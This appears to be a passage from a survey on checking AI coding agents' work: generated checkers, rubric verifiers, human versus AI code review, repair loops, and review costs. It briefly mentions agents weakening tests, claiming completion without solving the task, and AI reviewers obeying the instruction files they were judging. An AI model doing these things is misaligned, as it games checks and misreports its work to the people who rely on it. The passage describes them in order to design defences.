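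Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary harnesses, all running GLM-5.2, by how well their checkers agreed with the official ones. On tau2-bench's customer service tasks, Veritas had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, against 0.73 for the best ordinary harness. Without the nine principles, its kappa fell to 0.25 because the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct work.

The benefit for code is less clear. On 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Veritas scored 0.72 and the best ordinary harness 0.69, but a second run of Veritas scored 0.74, so the lead is about as large as the variation between runs. The rule library was not used, because Veritas uses it only when the checker can read the agent's conversation. The patches were also artificial: the correct fix, an empty patch, and the correct fix with one line missing. A real agent's wrong patch is usually harder to recognise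 than an empty one.

Veritas still tended to reject too much. On Terminal-Bench, its checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official checkers, by contrast, tended to accept wrong work. When a generated checker rejects work, it therefore makes sense to check the condition that failed before the code.

### Checklists drawn from the repository

A check that runs code needs a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, which can be slow or impossible to set up. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, avoid this by having a model explore the repository and then write a checklist for the task. The items cover whether the patch changes the right places and nothing else, whether it meets the request, whether it cheats (for example by weakening tests), and whether it should behave correctly when run. Each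 item has a weight from 1 to 3. Another model then reads the patch and marks each item as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of items met.

A checklist for the booking function might have "back-to-back bookings do not clash" with a weight of 3 and "only the overlap function changes" with a weight of 1. The faulty version would meet only the second item and score 1 out of 4.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method by generating 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder and using different checks to pick the best one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists, and GPT-5 used them to grade the attempts.

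| How the attempt was picked | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| Running tests that Sonnet 4.5 had written | 49.0% |
| A model's estimate from the problem and patch alone | 50.2% |
| Checklist from the repository | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice, using the official tests | 65.6% |

Reading the code with a good checklist beat running tests, at least when a model had written both the checklist and the tests. The tests had to run in the project's environment and give different results for good and bad patches, and if the model failed to produce a test file, the score was zero. The result is not evidence against tests that a project's own developers have written over many years. Picking the best of 16 patches is also easier than deciding whether one patch is good enough, because the checklist only has to rank them.

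Patches that passed the official tests sometimes lost marks on the checklists. GPT-5 reviewed these criticisms on a sample of tasks and rated 54% as useful, usually because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were mostly redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. No person checked these ratings. Even the developers' own fixes lost some marks, because checklists could be too rigid about where the edit should go. The generated checkers in *VerifierBench* had a similar weakness.

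### Judges trained to replace execution

Another way to avoid setting up the project is to train a model to predict its test results. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a judge from a small model with 9 billion parameters. The judge takes the reported problem, a reference patch and the patch under review, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. Separate copies of the model then search the repository for answers without running anything. The judge uses these answers to estimate the probability that the patch is correct.

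Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model work through the same steps on 3,700 problems whose test results they already had. They then trained the small model to imitate only the attempts whose verdicts matched those results.

The scores here are AUC, the same measure as Advani's AUROC. Dockerless reached 0.81 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.72 on a benchmark covering several programming languages. GPT-5.4, with no special training for the job, reached 0.76 and 0.60. At 0.72, the judge would rate a faulty patch above a correct one more than a quarter of the time, which is a lot for a tool that replaces tests.

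Dockerless was good enough for its main purpose, training coding models. A model trained on its scores solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and one trained on real test results solved 62.4%. Both started from the same version, which solved 60.6%, so the gains were too small to show much difference between the two signals.

Dockerless is much less useful for a verification pass because it needs a correct patch to compare with, and a user who already had one would not need the agent. It also learned from test results, so it has probably picked up some of the tests' mistakes.

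### Matching the method to the fault

None of these studies runs all the methods on the same faults, so the pairings in the table are inferences from separate experiments.

| Fault | Most suitable check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change breaks something that used to work | The project's existing tests | The new overlap rule stops the calendar page from loading |
| The code is wrong in a case the request mentions | A test that takes its answer from the request | Back-to-back bookings clash |
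| The code is wrong on an input nobody mentioned | A critic that has to supply a breaking input | The function fails for a booking that runs past midnight |
| The program stores the wrong result | A program that reads the stored data | The page says "booked" but the database has no booking |
| Part of the work is missing or fake | Reading the patch with a checklist from the request | Nothing in the patch deals with cancelled bookings |
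| The project cannot run on the checker's computer | Reading with a template that forces the critic to trace each case | The booking system needs a payment service that the checker cannot reach |

Reading the code and running tests can work together to catch a bug that lets two customers book the same room at the same moment. An ordinary test makes one request at a time, so it misses the bug. A critic reading the code can spot the gap between checking for a clash and saving the booking, but its complaint is only a prediction. To confirm it, the critic can write a test that pauses the first request in that gap and lets the second one through. If both bookings end up in the database, the user has proof of the fault.

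## Human review compared with critic models

Before coding agents, programmers usually checked a patch by having another programmer read it. Many teams still expect a critic model to match human review, but how well people review code depends on what the review is for.

Human reviewers look for bugs, but they also judge whether a change is a good idea and fits the project. In many teams, a patch can't enter the main code until someone approves it, and that person then shares responsibility for it. A programmer looking for bugs in the booking function could notice that back-to-back bookings clash. The hotel manager might realise that the request itself was a mistake, because rooms need an hour for cleaning. A critic model that checks the code against the request would miss that mistake.

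### How many faults people find

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, which used assigned roles, checklists and meetings. Fagan reported that in some cases these inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. Teams have since replaced most of this procedure with quick reviews of pull requests, so his figure is a poor guide to what reviewers catch now.

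Other measurements are mostly lower. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 43% of the defects reading the code in their own way and 35% using a checklist, but the difference was not significant. The same paper cites an average of 57% for software inspections. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) mentions a product for which inspection found 82% of the defects, but that figure leaves out defects nobody ever found. The paper also cites an experiment in which the reviewers' expertise predicted the number of defects found better than any feature of the procedure did.

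In a more recent experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*) planted 48 problems in small Python and Java programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review the programs. Developers working without AI help found a median of 50% of the problems in the program they reviewed. That figure is not really a rate for bugs, because most of the problems were things like duplicated code or misleading documentation, and only 22% of the Java problems and 36% of the Python problems affected what the program did.

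None of these numbers can be compared with Claude Opus 5's scores on CRBugBench, because the tests used different faults. OpenAI's test of CriticGPT did give people and a critic model the same planted bugs, but only in short answers.

### What makes people miss things

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. Human reviewers were less likely to catch the flaw when the change touched more directories. They were more likely to catch it when the review took longer and when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work.

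Reviewers in the Chromium study were also more likely to notice a flaw if the change was a bug fix, while critics in CRBugBench did worse on bug fixes. If that difference is real, a person would be most useful where critics are weak, but the Chromium study covered only security flaws in one project.

The order of the files can also affect what human reviewers catch. In a controlled experiment, *First Come First Served* (2022), participants were less likely to find a bug involving an unusual input when its file came last. The results for the other planted bug were inconclusive.

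Some human reviewers report nothing in buggy code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Enough participants left no comment on the buggy code that the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

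### How far reviewers agree

Two competent people often disagree about whether a finding is right. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers marked each of 18 reported findings as genuine, a false positive or impossible to determine. They were unanimous on six. Pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time on average, and the published kappa of 0.13 implies that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement. Some of the disagreement was about what the software should do.

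Severity is also hard to agree on. Two developers rated the severity of the problems from Tufano and colleagues' experiment on a three-point scale. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.315, though they rarely gave opposite ratings. Human judgement is therefore a rather unreliable standard for measuring a critic's false alarms.

Reviewers' verdicts can also depend on who they think wrote the code. Butler and colleagues randomly labelled the author of each piece of code as a junior or senior engineer, and as having used AI or not. Engineers rated the same code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when its author was labelled senior. The AI label made no detectable difference, perhaps because 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code themselves. The seniority label did not change how many comments reviewers left, so it may have affected their opinion of the code more than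 their search for bugs.

### Would maintainers merge patches that pass the tests?

How well code fits a project is partly a matter of taste, which makes it hard to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure it with the help of maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three established Python projects.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

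Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted the other attempts at these tasks as rejected without asking the maintainers, after a check of 27 tasks found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect from such inconsistent judges and divides every result by it. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, the corrected score is 50%.

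METR reports that the average gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer was 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it. The other figures in the table are averages over the five models and follow from these two gaps.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Attempts a maintainer would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

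Maintainers would have merged about four in ten of the patches that passed, or nearly six in ten after the correction. METR summarizes this as maintainers turning down roughly half.

The correction assumes that the maintainers' rejections of human patches were noise. If they had good reasons, such as stricter project standards since the original merge, those reasons would also apply to AI patches and the correction is too generous. If they recognised some of the human patches as already merged, 68% is too high and the correction is too small, but a gap remains in either case.

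Maintainers rejected some code for poor quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. They rejected other code because it broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed bugs as well as bad style. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, which may have made them more cautious, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

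METR does not call this a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would get comments and try again. METR also found that the tests showed faster progress over time than the maintainers' decisions did, but the evidence for this difference was weak, and the difference largely disappeared when METR kept only the best models of their time.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with later models. The nearest successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks and writing a rubric for what they would merge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the benchmark's "Diamond" measure, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026).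 These low scores don't show whether METR's gap has closed, because the tasks are different and the maintainers set their standards in advance instead of judging each patch.

### What people notice and critics miss

The clearest evidence about judgement comes from reviews of instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which no test can check. Many projects now use these files to tell coding agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 2,870 pull requests that changed such files and sorted the reviewers' comments by topic, without knowing who had written each comment. The table shows some of the 16 topics.

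| What the comment was about | Share of people's comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A statement about the project is false | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content adds nothing | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| A command or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The file contradicts another file or rule | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

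Human reviewers mostly raised points that depend on knowing the project. One maintainer noticed that a file described a folder the project had never had. Another asked whether the team wanted agents to use a certain feature at all, which is a separate question from whether the file is correct.

The researchers then ran three AI reviewers on the old pull requests, with the full repository available, and checked each one's findings against 1,912 concerns that people had raised. OpenCode, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 3.9% of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 found 1.3%. Together they found 6.9%. Pull request authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that every AI reviewer missed, so most of these were substantive.

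These critics' own input may also have compromised their reviews. Coding agents load instruction files automatically, and in several cases the reviewer followed the rules it was supposed to be judging. A verification pass run inside the repository could have the same problem if the coding model has edited the instruction file.

The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. The benchmark contains only concerns that people raised, so people automatically score 100%, and nobody tested how many of the AI reviewers' valid points people would have found. A third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters, which suggests that a better prompt might help. One of the paper's examples of an invented fact is also doubtful. Two AI reviewers said that Java 25, not Java 21, was the latest version with long-term support. Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025,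 so the models may have been judging an old file by newer facts.

The results apply less to ordinary code, which has tests and defined behaviour. Critics did much better on the human comments in c-CRAB, though they were weak on maintainability and project conventions there too.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company and interviewed 24. Of those asked whether their reviewing had shifted to higher-level matters such as design and intent, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

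They don't always succeed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix for an email problem that would have damaged how people view mail almost all of the time. The team realised this only after adding the change to the code.

### What critics notice and people miss

The lower half of the table shows that the critics are good at comparing one file with another and at noticing a command that can't run, work that people find tedious. Some of the bugs that Opus 5 found in CRBugBench had got past whatever human review took place before the merge.

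Critics also look at parts of a change that people skip. Most changes to instruction files are part of larger pull requests, and a person reading the code may ignore the instruction file. The figures below come from the same 2,870 pull requests, counting only those that a person or AI system had reviewed.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Pull requests | Someone commented on the instruction file | Someone raised a concern about it |
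|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 882 | 47% | 27% |
| AI only | 484 | 70% | 40% |
| Both | 530 | 84% | 67% |

Typos count as concerns here, which makes the AI reviewers look better than they are, and projects that use AI review may differ from those that don't. Still, a reviewer who reads a file superficially can catch problems that an expert who never opens it will miss. About 19% of human comments on these files were approvals with no other feedback, while 39.5% of the AI comments were summaries that didn't evaluate the change.

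The combined row is the most encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people and critic models help each other. Pull requests that attract more reviewers may have more problems to find.

### What happens when a person starts from an AI review

A critic model could make human review worse if people stop looking for problems once it has reported. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a developer worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already mentioned any other problems.

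Tufano and colleagues ran a similar test in which each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions. In one, the developer worked alone, and in another, the developer started from a review written by ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4. On average, the ChatGPT reviews identified 42% of the planted problems.

Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone. If they had kept everything ChatGPT got right and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached about 71%. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median and some problems were probably hard for everyone. But it suggests the developers added much less to the reviews than they could have found without help.

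Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total. Those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371, mostly near the places it had marked. The developers who used ChatGPT's reviews reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a list of every planted problem and presented it as AI output. Developers kept essentially all of it but saved no significant time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of help made them more confident in their reviews. So even a perfect critic doesn't remove the work of human review if the reviewer can't tell that it is perfect.

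In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants had to accept or reject a suggested edit that was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong edits more often when the surrounding code was complex. The results did not support a difference between edits labeled as written by a person and those labeled as written by an AI system, so the risk seems to come more from having a ready-made suggestion than from a special trust in machines.

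Neither experiment gave people a clean automated report on faulty code, which is what they would see if a verification pass wrongly accepted the work. The effect could be stronger in that case, because a clean report doesn't point the reader to any part of the code to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still calls for controlled studies of over-trust and fatigue.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted comments. In their experiment, seeing it first narrowed what people looked at. Developers may not like waiting for it, though. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred to get the AI review at the start, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

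### Whether a person should always decide last

Some organisations already forbid or require human code review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to agents at the software company StrongDM that humans must not review code. Guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and from the security group OWASP require a person to review every pull request.

The case for always having a person review the work rests on the problems described above that critics miss, and on the need for someone to answer for the result. The case against it is mainly the volume of code to review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted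 AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. For 45%, review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

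CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if managers believe that human review can't keep up. Newman and colleagues found similar strain without such a sponsor. However, their response rate was only 9%, and most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. About a third of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

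Most surveyed developers who used AI for review said it made their reviews better and faster, but they found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than developers who did not use it. Newman and colleagues think this is probably because heavy workloads push people to use AI.

The earlier example of 1,000 completion claims can illustrate the effect of a final human check. The critic catches 60% of faulty work and flags 20% of sound work. Suppose a person then reads everything the critic passed, spends 30 minutes on each item and finds half of the remaining faults.

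| | Author right 70% of the time | Author right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Items the person reads | 680 | 780 |
| Faults among them | 120 | 20 |
| Faults the person finds | 60 | 10 |
| Hours of reading per fault found | about 6 | 39 |

Catching one bug probably takes more than 39 hours of human review, because faults that get past a critic tend to be harder for people to find too. Even 39 hours is worth spending only if the bug would be very expensive. Requiring a person to read everything is therefore hard to justify as a way to find bugs when the author model is reliable and the stakes are low.

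The calculation leaves out intent, but judging intent doesn't always require reading the code. The person who asked for the booking function can book two adjacent slots on the page and see whether the result is what the hotel needs. This takes a few minutes and uses knowledge that the critic doesn't have.

Responsibility doesn't depend on reading every line either. When asked in the LeadDev survey who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. If the approver hasn't understood the change, their approval mostly determines who gets blamed.

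One compromise is to have a person decide which changes need human review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a named "Review Responsible" who judges whether the AI review is enough, given how critical or complex the change is. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, would send changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. He says most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review, but gives no defect rates for them.

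This only works if people can tell which changes are risky, and 68% of the LeadDev respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which ones need closer scrutiny. A team that accepts low-risk changes on a critic's approval could have a person read a random sample of them before seeing the critic's report. If that person keeps finding serious faults, the team is classifying risky changes as low-risk.

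## Repair loops, cost and results in deployment

*The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes a system that can respond to a critic's verdict by accepting the work, sending it back for repair or passing it to a person. Wang and Smith write for OpenHands, which offers the system to customers. A small model scores the agent's work during the run, and if the score is low, the system can stop the run or make the agent try again. A second model reviews each pull request and rates its risk, and high-risk changes go to a person instead of merging automatically.

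A repair produces new work, so in Jarmak's design the repaired version needs its own verdict and the rejected version keeps its rejection. The agent can't complete the task just by announcing that it has fixed the fault. Jarmak reports that in one set of 1,750 runs by four models, one model submitted work every time but solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

### A repair that helps and a repair that harms

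Suppose the critic reports that the booking agent's original function treats 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 as a clash, although the user allowed back-to-back bookings. The agent changes both comparisons to "less than". The harness reruns the agent's two tests and the critic's example, all three pass, and it accepts the work.

Suppose the agent had written the correct function. The critic claims that it misses bookings that touch and that the second comparison must be "less than or equal", so the agent changes the comparison.

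| Version | Comparisons | 9 to 10, then 10 to 11 | 10 to 11, then 9 to 10 | Critic's next finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | < and < | no clash | no clash | The second comparison is wrong (false) |
| After one repair | < and <= | clash | no clash | The answer depends on the order (true) |
| After two repairs | <= and <= | clash | clash | None |

The first repair creates a real bug, and the second makes the function consistently wrong. The critic now accepts the same faulty function as in the first example. The agent's two tests pass at every stage, so they don't reveal the errors. The harness could have stopped this by requiring the critic to give an input, an expected answer and the sentence in the request that supports that answer. The critic would then have had to claim that 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 should clash, which contradicts the user.

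A repair loop helps overall only if it fixes more faulty work than it breaks sound work. In the earlier example of 1,000 completion claims, the critic flags 30 faulty and 190 sound pieces of work from the stronger author model. If the model fixes half of the faulty ones, the loop gains 15 sound results, but breaking 8% of the 190 sound pieces would cancel that gain. With the weaker author model, the loop fixes 90 faulty pieces, and the model would have to break 64% of the 140 flagged sound pieces to cancel the gain.

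### Critique alone and critique with test output

Three methods from 2023 set the pattern for these loops. *SCOPE* (2026), a code generation method, builds on them and summarises what each contributed. In Self-Refine, a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output. Reflexion adds a memory of what went wrong in earlier attempts. Self-Debug gives the model the results of running its program and has it explain the code. All three improved results without changing the model's weights, but a loop that mixes several kinds of feedback doesn't show which kind helped.

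*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) uses placebos to separate the possible causes of improvement in repair loops. Code models repaired their own failed programs after receiving the failed code, facts from running it, both, neither, or a placebo text with the same layout and number of bullet points. The benefit came from concrete cases in which the program had given the wrong result, and was not explained by verbal self-critique or a second look at the failed code. For the booking function, "9 to 10 and 10 to 11 returned clash, expected no clash" should therefore help more than "check your boundary conditions". The models were small, and the experiment could not isolate the effect of showing the code because prompts that included it were also longer.

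Whether a repair loop succeeds also depends on the type of fault. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models compiler errors and test results after each attempt at a programming problem. Models that reason before answering kept improving over the rounds and improved far more than the others. Syntax errors and crashes were much easier to fix than faulty logic, which is the kind of fault in the booking function.

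A failing test also doesn't show where the fault is. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes FLARE, a system in which a small model marks suspicious lines before the repair, because test failures are too coarse and self-critique too general to locate a fault. But starting again may work better than pointing at lines. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026), new attempts beat repairs aimed at suspicious lines for two of the three models. The comparison is easy to get wrong, as the researchers found five defects in their own experimental code, each of which had changed a result. When the models had only the public tests, as they would in practice, none of the differences was conclusive.

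The quality of the test matters as well. *ExecCritic* (2026) uses one agent to write a test for the reported bug and another to repair the code. With untrained agents, the test could help or hurt repair, depending on which model wrote it. The researchers then trained each agent for its own job. The harness froze the test during repair, so the repair agent could not weaken it. Together the trained agents solved 72.6% of the tasks, 4.3 percentage points more than the trained repair agent without a test.

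Critique without execution does little to improve real patches. In an experiment in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a model reviewed and revised patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer had guidance distilled from earlier failures but could not run tests.

| Result on the benchmark's tests | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed before and after review | 405 |
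| Failed before and after review | 85 |
| Failed before, passed after | 8 |
| Passed before, failed after | 2 |

The review fixed 8 of 93 failing patches and broke 2 of 407 passing ones, a net gain of 1.2 percentage points. In one of the two losses, it removed part of a working fix to Sphinx, a documentation tool.

The review also changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both times. In six of these cases, the researchers confirmed that the revised patch added behaviour that the reported issue or existing documentation called for. The benchmark's tests missed these improvements, so the measured net gain of six tasks probably understates the benefit slightly. An earlier comparison, on 44 selected tasks with a Claude model, found no benefit on the tests. The original patches solved 33 tasks, and the patches solved 33 after guided review and 32 after ordinary review.

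### When to end the loop

Some loops run until the critic finds no more problems. OpenHands has a command that fixes whatever the checks flag and pushes again until everything passes, and the first Jules critic worked similarly. This is a weak stopping rule because it gives faulty work repeated chances to pass.

Suppose the author model can't fix a certain fault and the critic catches it 60% of the time. If the critic's verdicts in different rounds are independent, the fault has a 40% chance of getting through the first round, a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting through by the third, and a 92% chance by the fifth. If the critic instead gives the same verdict every time and catches the fault in the first round, the loop never ends. Real critics probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

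The coding model is unlikely to end the loop by declining to make more changes. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), researchers asked agents running on five models to refactor each of 60 codebases ten times in a row. Refactoring means tidying code without changing what it does. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 smaller codebases, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit after about three turns on average, while the GPT models usually kept going until around the tenth. Most of the late edits were incidental changes.

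Vague requests for improvement can also make code worse. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), models that had not found a correct solution within three or four rounds rarely found one later, and one Claude model's code grew more than fortyfold. These models are older and were given no test output, but Song also found that reviews got worse when repeated in one conversation.

The usual alternative is a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) objects that a fixed limit doesn't depend on what the model has written. It proposes stopping when successive versions differ in meaning by less than a small threshold for several rounds in a row, though a loop isn't guaranteed to settle in this way. A further problem for code is that replacing "less than" with "less than or equal" barely changes the text but reverses the answer for back-to-back bookings.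 A loop can also settle on a wrong answer, as in the last row of the booking table.

A better rule is to derive the checks from the request before the first repair and keep them fixed, as *ExecCritic* does with its test. The harness accepts the work when it passes these checks and the project's older tests. After two or three failed repairs, the harness sends the remaining findings to a person. Similarly, after several fundamentally different approaches have failed, OpenHands' testing agent reports what it could not verify. Nobody appears to have tested this whole rule, and the limit of two or three is a guess based on how quickly repairs stop helping.

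### Checking only some steps

Checks can also run before the work is finished. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to score an agent's next action, such as an edit or a command, before the agent carries it out. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the harness runs the highest-scoring one.

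To train the verifier, the researchers took 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had stronger and weaker models propose actions at each step. They ran the proposed actions to see what happened, and GPT-5.6 scored them. The table shows results for the agent model MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
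| The agent's model picks the best of three complete attempts | none | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| The agent's model checks every step | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| A small untrained model checks every step | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| SWE-Verifier | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

SWE-Verifier cost about a third as much as having the agent's own model check every step, and it solved slightly more tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, it raised the share of tasks solved from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost.

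The gain over no checking is small. On MiniMax-M2.7, checking solved about nine more tasks out of 500, while the unchecked agent's results varied by about 1.4 percentage points between runs. The researchers counted the small verifier as free, and they chose its threshold for MiniMax on 202 tasks from the same benchmark. The method also missed much of the possible improvement, since always choosing a successful attempt when any of the three succeeded would have solved 82.2% of the tasks.

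In a preliminary experiment, checking worked best near the end of a task. The agent solved 76.6% of the tasks when the verifier checked only the steps in which it wrapped up its work. It solved 75.0% when the verifier checked every fifth step, slightly fewer than with no checking. Each of these settings had only one run. The agent solved at most 70.2% when it knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and had to offer varied alternatives, apparently because producing them disrupted its normal way of working.

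SWE-Verifier doesn't judge the completion claim, so a team would still need to check the finished work. The team could apply the same idea to that check, using a cheap model to choose which patches get an expensive review. The risk is that patches with faults the cheap model can't recognise would skip that review.

### What a review costs

Anthropic bills Code Review by the amount of text the models process and says a review costs $15 to $25 on average, with larger and more complex pull requests costing more. At launch in March 2026, a review usually took about 20 minutes.

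The price of a repair loop also depends on whether a team chooses one review per pull request, a review after every push, or reviews on request. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, reviewing every push multiplies the cost by the number of pushes. Even with reviews on request, every push after the first requested review triggers another. A loop with three repairs would then need four reviews and cost $60 to $100 at the average price. Administrators can set a monthly spending cap.

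He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that gave its developers unlimited AI coding tools. In April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, and active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests. That comes to about $19 per pull request, which is about what one review by Anthropic's product costs. Reviewing every pull request once would add roughly $660 to $1,110 per developer each month. The comparison is rough because it leaves out developers' time and the two averages come from different sets of pull requests.

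Reviews can be much cheaper. Claude Opus 5, working as a single agent, cost about $3 per review in CRBugBench. The next table applies both prices to the same 1,000 completion claims, assuming the critic catches 60% of the faults.

| | Author right 70% of the time | Author right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught in 1,000 reviews | 180 | 30 |
| Cost per fault at $20 a review | $111 | $667 |
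| Cost per fault at $3 a review | $17 | $100 |

The time people spend on false alarms comes on top of these costs.

### Results in real projects

The company that He and colleagues studied is the best-documented case of AI review replacing human review. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

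| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |

The researchers checked two measures, and neither suggested that more bugs got through. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

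These are reassuring but weak signs. The large increase in pull requests lowers the share of reverts, and the researchers could not see whether a later fix touched the same files. They had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code was to maintain. AI writing and AI review also spread at the same time, so the study can't show what the automated reviewers contributed.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared outcomes by type of reviewer for public GitHub pull requests written by coding agents. They included only pull requests that had comments but no formal approval or rejection.

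| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only review bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Pull requests with comments only from bots may be ones that no maintainer cared about, and those are less likely to merge however good the review is. So the difference doesn't show that the bots' reviews were worse.

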